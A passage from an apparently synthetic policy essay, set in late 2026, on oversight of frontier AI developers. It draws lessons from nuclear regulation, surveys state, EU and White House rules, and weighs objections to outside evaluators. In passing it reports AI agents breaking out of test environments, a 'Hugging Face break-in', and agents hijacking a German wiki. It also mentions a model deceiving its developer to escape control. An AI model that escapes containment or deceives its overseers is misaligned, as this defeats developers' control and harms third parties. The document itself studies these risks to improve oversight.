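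INPO and the NRC can also both miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where an earlier incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. A lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the pressure. The NRC had recently let the plant run about six weeks past the date it had wanted for an inspection.

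In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. He argued that AI companies, like nuclear companies, are exposed to one another's conduct, because a reckless company puts pressure on the rest to follow. He still considered government regulation essential, but thought the companies should act before they lost their credibility through an accident.

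AI companies do share a danger, as nuclear utilities did, but two other conditions are missing. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their weaknesses. AI companies compete for the same customers, and Anthropic's redactions show how much they want to hide from rivals. The utilities also knew that the NRC could close a plant, whereas no American regulator has comparable power over AI companies.

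These conditions are weakening in the nuclear industry itself. Futurism, citing E&E News, reports that several nuclear start-ups have avoided requests to join INPO. A new company with no reactors running has less to lose from a rival's accident than an established operator does, and it gains more by moving fast. The AI Now Institute says presidential orders in 2025 also reduced the NRC's independence.

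AI companies could begin with something narrower than INPO, such as inspecting the barriers around each other's test environments. Those barriers failed at several companies within a few months, and a visiting engineer could check whether a test environment was connected to the internet without learning how a rival trains its models.

### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or their superiors, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

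New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

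Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The deadline for reporting serious incidents is 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when it received it.

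The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement.

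| Measure | Problem it could reduce | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Quiet departures from a company's own standards; in California, fear of speaking up | Companies write the standards, and no outsider has to test them |
| Illinois law | Biased judgement of a company's own work | Everything before the audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Reliance on a company's word; launches under schedule pressure | Possibly, tests on models before release |
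| White House Accord | Warnings that never reach the board | Companies that break their promises |

None of these measures limits how fast companies may develop more capable models. Rules that bind every large company do make it less rewarding to skip the same precautions as a rival, but only the precautions that the rules cover.

The reporting laws would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the incidents that California's law lists involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but the staff who saw the message board in May would have had to recognise it as such a case. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and disclosed it publicly by the next day, well within New York's shorter limit.

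Tests before release may fall outside the AI Act, as lawyers disagree about whether its exemption for research covers them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could settle the question. The Commission could then keep a model off the European market, but that would not stop a company from training the model or using it internally. Chan told reporters that companies' published evaluations may not reflect their internal use of models, where some safeguards are often off.

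### Objections to outside checks

People who check a company may come to share its views. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with someone at the company, would normally have to stand aside. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but friendship can bias evaluators even if they own no shares.

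METR's finding about the early warning threshold is some evidence against complete capture. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and even that may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act.

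Outside expertise is also scarce. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to assess frontier models mainly by building them, so the gap in expertise between companies and outsiders grows each year. They want evaluators who need neither a developer's cooperation nor its money. Those evaluators would still have to recruit from the companies or compete with them for staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, shows that a public body can hire some of these people. But SE Gyges's complaint that METR has too few staff would also apply to most of the alternatives.

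More checkers can even make a system less safe, as Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on nuclear security. Suppose that two auditors each catch 90 percent of serious faults and work independently. Together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If each takes less care because the other is there, and catches only 60 percent, they miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or 16 percent, which is worse than one careful auditor working alone. Something like this happened with the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence relied on BAE to do the analysis and on QinetiQ to check it, and QinetiQ relied on BAE's having done it properly.

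Companies will soon have internal safety teams, auditors under the accord, auditors under Illinois law and evaluators such as METR, so each could easily accept another's work without examining it. Each auditor could publish a list of what it examined itself and what it accepted from others. Such a list would have shown how little QinetiQ had examined itself.
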